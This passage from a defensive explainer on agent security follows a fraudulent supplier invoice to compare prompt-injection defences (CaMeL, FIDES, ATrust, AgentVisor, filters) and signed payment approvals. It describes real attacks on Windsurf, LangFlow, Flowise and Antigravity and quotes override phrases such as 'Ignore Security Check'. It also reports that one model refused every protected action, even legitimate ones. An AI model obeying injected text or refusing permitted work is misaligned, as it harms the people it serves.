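Authority is harder to trace when several agents handle a request. Suppose Northfield's agent tells the bookkeeping agent that the manager has approved the payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes this on to a payment agent. The payment agent trusts the bookkeeping agent, but neither of the agents that relayed the message had the authority to approve anything.

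Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, describe such systems with three separate structures: which agents can send messages to which, whose signatures together authorize an action, and which agents can request it from a tool. They also measure how many independent signers an attacker must compromise to authorize an action on the basis of a false claim. If 𝒬ₓ contains every group of signers that can authorize action *x*, the number is the size of the smallest group:

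*κ*(*x*) = min |*Q*| for *Q* ∈ 𝒬ₓ

If one manager can approve a payment, *κ* is 1. If any two of three managers must sign, *κ* is 2, no matter how many agents pass the message along. Managers count separately only if each controls a separate credential, so two managers who share a password count as one.

To test how models handle such claims, the researchers gave an agent tasks containing a statement such as "the expense is approved". The agent could request the protected action, do something safe such as ask for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had a version in which the statement was true and one in which it was false, but the agent saw the same text in both. Because it could not tell them apart, the experiments measured how readily it relied on what it was told.

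One experiment used 60 tasks and varied the evidence that came with the statement. The table shows how often the models chose the protected action when the statement was false.

| Evidence shown with the statement | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Official-sounding words | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A verified identity for the source | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
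| Evidence that was out of date or covered something else | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata that gave no authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

With verified identity, Nemotron stopped acting, even on true statements. It also reacted strongly to irrelevant metadata, so it is hard to say what caused the change. Claude never acted in this experiment, even when the statement was true, so its zeros reflect extreme caution and don't show that it can tell good approvals from bad ones.

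In an earlier experiment with 24 tasks, models saw evidence that combined a verified identity with delegated authority. When the statement was false, this evidence made Claude choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were similar when the statement was true. Models can therefore treat a credential as a reason to act without getting better at avoiding mistakes.

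A check in the tool worked far more consistently. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents invalid proofs of authorization in 48 tasks, and the tool verified each proof before carrying out an action.

| Model | Requested the action despite an invalid proof | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

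The zeros in the last column follow from the tool's design, provided that no request can bypass the check. The other column shows how much the firm would depend on its choice of model if there were no check. After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers gave the agent the correct record, and it chose a safe action every time.

The check could not detect a false statement that had enough valid signatures. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks. False statements never led to the protected action when there were too few compromised signers to make a valid proof, and always did when there were just enough. The researchers had chosen Llama partly because it behaved as expected in a pilot, so this result confirms how the check works but is weak evidence about other models.

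Agents that relay a message can also change its meaning. When the wording of the final message stayed the same, none of 27 comparisons between delivery routes showed a large effect on the agents' choices. When the relaying agents could rewrite the message, the route mattered for some models. In one setting, switching between two routes lowered by 33.3 points the rate at which GPT-5.4 acted on false statements, but raised Llama's rate by 6.7 points. The routes differed in several ways at once, so these figures do not show whether a longer chain is more dangerous.

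All the tasks were artificial, and not every experiment included every model. For the bookkeeping firm, the result about the tool is more dependable. The payment agent can pass along a claim that the manager approved something, but the bank's tool or the host accepts only proof that the manager signed.

### Approving one payment

A manager's signature is only as reliable as the manager's understanding of what it covers. The definition of *κ* counts compromised signers, but an honest manager can also sign a false statement after reading a misleading summary. If the agent shows the same summary to two managers, it may mislead both, in which case the second signature adds little protection.

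The firm should treat each approval as permission for one action. "Pay this week's invoices" sets the agent a task and does not approve a transfer to an account the manager has never seen. Before such a transfer, the host should build the approval screen from the arguments of the pending tool call and the firm's own records. It should not use the model's description, which the email may have influenced. For the Northfield payment, the manager needs to see:

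- the amount and the invoice number, and whether the firm has already paid that invoice;
- the full account number, next to the different one on file;
- where the new number came from, and whether a member of staff has confirmed it with Northfield.

The host then has to make sure that the bank receives exactly what the manager approved. It can put the payee, account number, amount, currency and invoice number into a standard form and compute its hash, *h*. The manager's phone signs *h* together with an expiry time and a single-use nonce. Immediately before paying, the host computes the hash of the actual tool call *a* and applies this rule:

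Pay(*a*) = Verify(*k*, (*h*(*a*), *e*, *n*), *σ*) ∧ (now ≤ *e*) ∧ (*n* ∉ Used)

Here *k* is the manager's public key, *σ* the signature, *e* the expiry time and *n* the nonce. If the model changes one digit of the account number after the manager approves, the signature is no longer valid. If it repeats the call because the bank was slow to reply, the host finds that *n* has already been used. The private key must be inaccessible to the agent, or the agent could approve its own payments.

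Many applications offer an "always allow" button beside the button for a single approval. If a user chooses "always allow" for a bank's payment tool, that one considered decision gives the agent ambient authority to make later payments without further approval.

Even with a well-designed screen, the manager can't tell who owns the new account. Someone has to call Northfield first to confirm that.

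### When permission is the defence

In 2026 a security company and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much a user's permission can excuse. The dispute concerned MCP servers that run on the user's own computer. To start one, the host passes a program's name and arguments to a function in Anthropic's MCP software, which runs the program. The host and server communicate through STDIO, the standard channels for a program's text input and output. If the command does something other than start a server, such as delete files, the function still runs it, then returns an error because no server has started.

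OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in MCP's design. The danger arises when a developer lets outside text determine the command. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported more than ten serious flaws in separate products. OX Security's own upper estimate is 200,000 vulnerable servers, and the company sells products that detect the problem.

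Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That file lists which local servers to start. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their own code.

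The Model Context Protocol requires applications that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command in full and get the user's explicit approval. Users have a real chance to refuse in products that do this. According to OX Security, attacks on most of the coding tools it found vulnerable needed some action from the user.

Windsurf, a coding tool, did not meet that condition. In the attack OX Security describes, the user copied a prompt from a malicious website, and Windsurf's agent received hidden instructions from the same site. The agent added a new server to the configuration file, and Windsurf ran the attacker's command without showing the user what had changed. OX Security classifies the attack as needing no click, although the user had to copy the prompt.

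The reply that the user approved the command applies even less to services on the internet. LangFlow, a tool for building agents, let visitors submit a server configuration without logging in. The attacker was the only person who approved the command, and the owner of the computer never saw a request.

ARMO, another security company, accepts that the research is real but objects to singling out MCP, because code editors, package installers and Git have long run commands listed in configuration files. Any function that starts programs is dangerous if a stranger chooses the program, so this is a fair point about blame, but it does not make the LangFlow user any safer.

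OX Security wanted Anthropic to restrict the function to a list of approved commands, or to make developers set an option with "unsafe" in its name before the function would accept arbitrary commands. OX's own researchers got past such a list in Flowise, another tool for building agents. Flowise allowed only certain commands, including `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages, and the researchers gave `npx` an argument that told it to run something else. A useful list would therefore have to specify the arguments as well as the program. The "unsafe" option would block nothing by itself, but it would make risky code easy for a reviewer to find.

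### Approving out of habit

A person who receives many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. Anthropic acknowledges this "prompt fatigue" in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, and lets users and organisations approve frequently used safe commands in advance. The documentation includes no figure for how often this happens.

The approval rate would not measure the habit well. Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks for approval 1,000 times a year and two of the requests are fraudulent. A manager who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 per cent, and one who rejects only the two fraudulent requests has a rate of 99.8 per cent.

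A firm could learn more by occasionally inserting harmless test requests with wrong account numbers and counting how many its managers catch. It would need many tests, because a manager who misses one bad request in ten still has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9^30) of catching all of 30 tests. Managers who know about the tests may also read more carefully than usual.

Claude Code now depends less on users' attention because Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In this mode, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it flags as unsafe. Users can still write rules that forbid particular actions or require their approval.

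A classifier may work well for routine commands, but it has no authority over the bookkeeping firm's money and cannot verify whether Northfield has changed banks. The firm could let the host pay small invoices automatically when the account is on file and the amount is normal, and require a manager's approval for every new account. Automatic rules about which data may reach which tool could further reduce the number of requests. The manager would then see a few requests a month, each with a clear reason to read it carefully.

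### Signed payment mandates

When an agent buys something, the seller and the bank may also want evidence that a person authorized the purchase, especially if that person later denies it. An approval that only the firm's host can check is of little use to them. A payment mandate is a signed statement, which other companies can verify, of what an agent may pay for.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, defined three kinds in its first version:

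| Mandate | When it applies | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Cart mandate | The user is present at the purchase | The exact goods and price, which the user approves and signs |
| Intent mandate | The user is away when the agent buys | The conditions the agent must meet, such as a price limit |
| Payment mandate | The payment goes to the card network and the bank | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present |

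An access token specifies which program may call a service and with what permissions. A cart mandate is signed by the user and covers a single purchase, so the signature is no longer valid if an agent changes the price afterwards. The seller signs the cart before the user does, committing to the same goods and price.

An intent mandate gives the agent more freedom, which also gives an attacker more room to persuade it. If the user signs a mandate to buy shoes for under $100, a dishonest page can still get the agent to choose poor shoes for $99. The signature proves that the purchase was within the limits, even if the user would have rejected it.

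AP2 began with shopping, but the bookkeeping firm could apply the same structure to invoices. A manager could sign a standing mandate that lets the agent pay Northfield up to $2,000 a month into the account on file. Any other account would need a new mandate for a single payment, and the firm would have to decide who may sign it. A mandate for the thief's account would still be valid if the manager signed it after reading only the email, so the firm could require a second signature from the employee who phoned Northfield.

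## Designs that limit what untrusted data can influence

A mandate limits what the agent may pay, but the firm must also decide which payment details an email may supply. It can do this before any email arrives by building the agent so that outside text can fill in only those details.

### Rules about combinations of abilities

The simplest approach is to leave out an ability. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things:

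- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes any text or images an attacker could get in front of the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, cites an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's program for writing code with agents. A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The instructions led Gemini to collect credentials and code from the user's files and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. Removing the agent's ability to read untrusted content, access private data or send data out would have stopped the theft.

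The trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose the firm builds an agent that reads and pays invoices but has no access to private data. The agent lacks one element of the trifecta, yet an email can still redirect a payment.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, covers that case. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes it as a formal version of Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The bookkeeping agent has all three, so under this rule it should not pay invoices on its own.

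An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still do harm by misinforming someone. If it could read the mailbox and the supplier register but could not pay or send anything, the Northfield email might lead it to tell the manager that the new account matches the register. The manager would then make the transfer by hand.

Both rules treat an ability as something the whole agent either has or lacks. An agent that pays invoices must read strangers' text, consult private records and move money, so the firm needs a way to separate those activities within the agent.

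### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text, once a model has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so each of their six patterns limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

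In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A customer-service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password-change page.

With **plan-then-execute**, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and send an email to John Doe's address. A malicious calendar entry can alter the body of the email, but it cannot change the recipient or add another call.

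**Map-reduce** gives each document to a separate model that has no harmful tools and must answer in a narrow format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but cannot use it to make the agent send other files to a stranger.

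The **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. An ordinary program called the orchestrator fills them in when it makes the call.

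In **code-then-execute**, the privileged model writes a complete program that specifies the tool calls, the jobs for quarantined models, and how values pass between them.

**Context minimisation** deals with attacks in the user's own request. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the host deletes the customer's words, and a model then writes the reply from the query's results.

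| Pattern | What untrusted text can still affect | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The choice of action, if the text is in the request itself | Read an email, or use one result to choose the next step |
| Plan-then-execute | The contents of planned calls | Take a new action because of something it has read |
| Map-reduce | The answer about its own document | Compare documents, or pass free text to the next step |
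| Dual LLM | The contents of a variable | Let the planner read the text and decide what to do |
| Code-then-execute | Values in the program, and any branch that depends on them | Handle a situation the program did not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The query made from the request | Return to the customer's exact words later |

The protection also depends on how many details the plan leaves for the model to fill in later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. If the model fills in the details of those commands after reading a malicious file, an attacker could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

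Even a narrow format may let an attacker's instructions through. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a strict description, with names of at most 30 characters. In a blog post about their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wonders whether 30 characters is short enough. An attacker might choose a name such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which includes a command for deleting files.

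### Labels that follow the data

The patterns restrict which actions the agent takes, but several still let an attacker choose what goes into an action. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling every value. The host stores the labels outside the model's text, so the sender of an email cannot edit them.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether a value is trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent calls a tool, the result gets a label at least as restrictive as everything that went into it:

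*ℓ*(result) = *ℓ*(call) ⊔ *ℓ*(arguments) ⊔ *ℓ*(data read)

The operator ⊔ combines labels. Combining a trusted value with an untrusted one gives an untrusted value. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text made from both.

Before each call, the host compares the labels with its policy. For a consequential action, the policy might require trusted arguments. For a message with content *a* going to a set of recipients *R*, it might require

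*R* ⊆ Readers(*a*)

If the bookkeeping agent drafted a reply to Northfield that quoted the boiler company's bank details, only the firm's staff would be allowed to read the draft. The host would therefore block the message, however persuasive the request had been.

Models make this harder because the host cannot tell which words in the context led to a particular output. If the host cautiously gives each output the label of the whole context, one untrusted email would block every later payment. Costa and colleagues therefore keep untrusted text out of the planner's context and store it in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern.

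### The invoice as a program

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to pay the week's invoices, and the model writes this program before it reads any mail:

```
for mail in mailbox.invoices(this_week):
    invoice = extract(mail, [number, amount, account])
    bank.pay(invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

The `extract` step gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns only the three fields. The hidden line in the Northfield invoice, which tells software to save the new account as confirmed, now has no effect because no step in the program writes to the supplier register. The email also cannot add steps that message a stranger or transfer money.

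The thief can still get paid, because the new account number is printed on the invoice. `extract` copies the number correctly, and the program sends the money to that account. The attack requires neither an injection nor a mistake by the quarantined model.

Labels make it possible to stop this payment with a short policy:

```
policy bank.pay(amount, account):
    account must come from the supplier register
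    amount must be at most 2000, unless a manager approves it
```

The email is untrusted, so `invoice.account` is untrusted as well, and the host refuses the call. The program has to get the number from the register instead:

```
for mail in mailbox.invoices(this_week):
    invoice  = extract(mail, [number, amount, account])
    supplier = register.find(domain = mail.verified_domain)
    if invoice.account != supplier.account:
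        hold(mail)
    else:
        bank.pay(invoice.amount, supplier.account)
```

The program looks up the supplier by the verified domain, which the host can label as trusted because it comes from the firm's own mail server. If the program used the name in the email instead, the rule for combining labels would make the result untrusted, and the host would refuse the payment.

The comparison in the fourth line uses an untrusted number, but a mismatch can only hold a payment. A thief could use this to delay payment of a genuine invoice, but wouldn't gain any money. If Northfield really has changed banks, the hold stops the money from going to an old account that may be closed. Someone can then phone Northfield to check the account number.

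The policy accepts an untrusted amount because requiring a trusted one would block every invoice. The sender can still overcharge by any amount up to the limit, and the host needs a separate check for invoices it has already paid.

The register needs its own policy, because otherwise a program could copy `invoice.account` into it and read the number back as trusted. The host must either keep the untrusted label on the stored value or let only staff write to that field.

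### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with tracking of untrusted data. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted language.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, a separate model without tools reads it.
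3. The interpreter marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through every later step.
4. Security policies determine whether the marked data may go into each tool call.

Willison called it the first credible solution he had seen to some of the problems prompt injection causes for agents with tools. The restricted language matters because the interpreter has to track every value, which would be much harder in an ordinary programming language.

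Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, tested CaMeL on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks, in which pages and messages often contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow. CaMeL held the attack success rate at or below 0.54 per cent on AgentDojo and at zero on AgentDyn with five models.

CaMeL also prevented agents from completing many legitimate tasks. Without an attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 70.9 to 33.9 per cent with GPT-4o and from 90.1 to 43.5 per cent with Kimi K2.5, a newer model. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the five models, even without an attack. Zhang and Lu developed a rival defence, and another team might have configured CaMeL to do better. Still, the failure with all five models suggests that the design doesn't suit these tasks,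 because a planner that receives only the user's request can't plan for instructions that first appear on a web page.

### FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planner keep making decisions as results come in. It hides a value from the planner only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, the planner might see the dates and amounts, which an outsider cannot tamper with, while the description that the sender wrote goes into a variable.

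If a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry for any meeting request, FIDES can work as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails. Their text goes into a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer and decides whether to continue.
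4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The host checks the policy, fills in the values and creates the entry.

The label also records the answer's format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. A policy can therefore accept such an answer from an untrusted source where it would reject free text.

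However, a lot can depend on a few bits. If the planner asked a quarantined model whether the manager had approved the Northfield payment, the thief would need only one bit, a false "yes", to get the payment through.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

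| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed about 50 per cent of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. GPT-4o caused part of this loss because it often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

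A better model cannot recover all of the loss. In 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 5 per cent of the office tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policies exist to prevent. A bookkeeping firm would have to redesign such jobs, for example by having staff enter standing instructions through a form that outsiders cannot access.

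The count of zero successful attacks excludes three that AgentDojo's own software recorded as successes against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues dismissed them after inspection. Across the defences they tested, they dismissed cases because the host had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only changed some text without redirecting the agent. An attack that only changes text can still do harm, for example if an email changes the summary the manager reads before approving a payment.

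The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm has no such list of attacks and must decide for itself which fields an outsider can write to. Wrongly labelling a payment reference as trusted would let an attacker through.

Even with correct labels, FIDES controls only where data goes, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent contacts one supplier when the firm's balance is low and another when it is high, the supplier it contacts learns something about the balance. Preventing this would mean blocking nearly every public action after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

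An agent can follow its policy and still make a wrong decision. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner classed a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. The policy allowed this because the planner had used only trusted data.

Several later systems build on these ideas. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that DualView gives the model symbols in place of a page's content, while the user sees the original page. Prismata determines how far to trust each tool during the task and restricts a web agent's actions accordingly. Zhang and Lu describe AgentSys, in which separate worker agents run the tools in isolation, and DRIFT, in which a planner predicts the sequence of tool calls and enforces rules on both the calls and the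 data.

### The case against fixed boundaries

Zhang and Lu argue that most existing defences block legitimate work because they use too little information, usually just the user's request, to decide what to trust. An agent that books a table may need to read an email address from a file, follow directions on the restaurant's page and enter a verification code from a message. The user mentioned none of these steps, so a strict defence may reject them all.

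Their system, ATrust, adds to the trusted information as the task proceeds. If *q* is the user's request and Δ*E*ₜ is what the system accepts at step *t*, the trusted set is

*E*₀ = *q*, *E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ followed by Δ*E*ₜ

After each tool call, a small model splits the result into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task, based on the request and everything accepted so far. It discards the unrelated segments, whether malicious or harmless, then condenses the rest and adds them to the trusted set that the agent uses to plan its next call. The small model is a version of Qwen3.5-4B that Zhang and Lu trained on 1,030 examples.

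The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The PromptArmor in the table is a filter, and these tests of it are not connected to the security firm's work on Antigravity. AuthGraph is a 2026 system that compares where data came from with what the user authorized.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: attack success rate | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attack success rate |
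|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 46.7% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 62.0% | 1.7% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AuthGraph | 58.0% | 1.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 18.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor (filter) | 21.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 66.8% | 1.2% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

ATrust used only 9 to 16 per cent more tokens than the unprotected agent. The benefit was smaller with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. On AgentDojo, ATrust lowered the success rate of attacks on this model from 8.3 to 0.5 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 82.4 to 77.1 per cent.

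One of their examples shows how a defence can cause a wrong payment. A user with a balance of $1,810 asked the agent to send Alice everything except what was needed for the electricity bill. The electricity company's page included an injected request for the user's bank login. PIGuard detected the injection and removed the whole page, including the form for retrieving the bill. The agent then guessed that the bill was $100 and sent Alice $1,710, which left too little for the actual bill of $156.90. DRIFT let the agent send the login to the attacker. With ATrust, the agent ignored the injected request and transferred the correct $1,653.10.

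ATrust works well on these tasks, but the results give less support to Zhang and Lu's explanation. In a test on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, they kept the trusted set fixed, containing only the user's request, and changed nothing else. The share of tasks completed under attack fell only from 46.2 to 42.6 per cent, still above the 37.0 per cent for an agent with no defence. The attack success rate rose from 3.6 to 14.0 per cent. Expanding the trusted set therefore mainly helped the small model reject attacks. Task completion probably fell so little because the agent could still read relevant text, whereas CaMeL's planner cannot.

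ATrust gives up a guarantee in exchange for this flexibility. If the code and labels are correct, the policy in the invoice program ensures that no account number from outside the register reaches `bank.pay`, whatever an email contains. The evidence for ATrust is the measured success rate of particular attacks, and other attacks could succeed more often.

The Northfield invoice is a difficult case for ATrust because the manager asked the agent to pay the invoice, which makes the new account number relevant to the task. A system that judges relevance would probably accept the number and then treat it as trusted when judging later results. Zhang and Lu designed ATrust to reject instructions that pursue a different goal from the user's, but a false account number does not change the goal of paying the invoice.

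ATrust was also more vulnerable to attacks that included claims of trust. When Zhang and Lu added the handwritten sentence "The following information sources are all trusted and useful" to the standard attack, its success rate more than tripled, from 3.6 to 12.1 per cent. PAIR, an automated method for improving attacks, raised the standard attack's rate to 8.3 per cent. Both rates are well below the 50.2 per cent for the undefended agent.

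A firm can combine these approaches. It could use ATrust to help the agent read web pages and follow legitimate directions, while the host enforces the register policy on payments. If ATrust accepted a false account number, the host would still refuse to pay into it.

### A second model that checks each call

Another way to keep the agent flexible is to let it read everything and check what it proposes to do. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, add a second model, the visor, which examines every tool call before the host carries it out. The visor never sees the raw emails or web pages. It gets the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call, and a short structured history of earlier calls with summaries of their results. It then asks three questions:

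- Does the agent's role allow it to use this tool?
- Does the call serve a goal that comes from the user's request or a legitimate earlier step?
- Do the arguments match the people, places and limits that the user specified?

If the call fails a check, the visor returns the reason and the agent proposes a new call. In one test under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7 per cent of tasks with this chance to correct itself and 13.3 per cent without it. But the host carries out the new call without checking it, so a call that repeated the mistake would go through. A host that handles payments should run the check every time.

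On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the most effective of seven attacks succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time without a defence and 0.7 per cent with AgentVisor. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85 per cent of tasks with or without AgentVisor. AgentVisor made each task take about 1.4 times as long, or 1.7 times when there was an indirect attack. The other six attacks succeeded only 2 to 4 per cent of the time against the unprotected agent, so the experiment provides little evidence of how AgentVisor would handle a wider range of strong attacks.

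Hiding the raw text from the visor removes the easiest way to deceive it. But the attacker can still affect the call's arguments and perhaps the summaries. In the Northfield case, the visor would see a payment to Northfield for the invoiced amount, which is what the manager asked for. The manager never specified an account number, so the visor would have nothing to compare the new one with unless an earlier register lookup appeared in the history. Even then, a language model would make the decision, so the visor does not meet the standard for a reference monitor.

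### Filters on tool results

A detection filter examines a tool result before the agent reads it. Munirathinam divides common filters into three types: those that look for suspicious phrases, those that use classifiers trained on examples of attacks, and those that compare new text with stored attacks. Filters are easy to add because they don't require changes to the rest of the agent.

Filters miss attacks written in ordinary language. Munirathinam ran the phrase-matching part of his own filter, prompt-shield, on 8,276 published attacks from three collections. It detected 64.0, 55.2 and 85.2 per cent of the attacks in the respective collections. It caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of indirect injections without such words. The Northfield email could contain just an invoice and a bank account, leaving nothing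 for a filter to find.

False alarms can do as much damage as missed attacks. Ying and colleagues found that a classifier based on the DeBERTa language model cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 85 to 40 per cent. The results for PIGuard and PromptArmor in the table above show the same problem under attack, because a filter that discards a whole page also discards the information the agent needed from it.

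A filter's score on known attacks is a poor guide to how well it will stop an attacker who can study it. Munirathinam built a detector that recognises reworded attacks by comparing text with known ones, much as biologists compare genetic sequences. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after he rewrote them using his knowledge of how it scored words.

In another small test, a detector of sudden changes in writing style missed every attack, but the full set of filters stopped them in all 20 cases. However, he had designed the attacks to beat only the style detector, so the test doesn't show how the full set would do against someone trying to beat all of it. The larger studies he summarises are less encouraging. Zhan and colleagues broke eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time, and Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90 per cent in tests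 of twelve defences.

### Which defences faced an attacker who adapts

| Defence | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested by Zhang and Lu | Fixed benchmark attacks |
| FIDES | One fixed type of attack |
| ATrust | Fixed benchmark attacks, attacks improved by PAIR, and one that falsely claimed to be trusted |
| AgentVisor | Seven handwritten types of attack, and a small test with instructions aimed at the visor |
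| prompt-shield | Published attacks, and small sets rewritten to evade individual detectors |

AgentVisor blocked all the attacks in its small adaptive test, which used phrases such as "Ignore Security Check". None of these defences faced an attacker as persistent as the one Yin and colleagues trained. ATrust, AgentVisor and the filters all rely on a model or detector to judge text, so their low attack success rates could rise considerably against such an attacker.

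Rewording an email cannot change its label, so this kind of training would not help much against CaMeL or FIDES. An attacker would do better to look for a field with the wrong label, a tool without a policy, or an argument that the policy does not restrict. In the invoice program, that argument is the amount, since an attacker would gain nothing by changing the account number.
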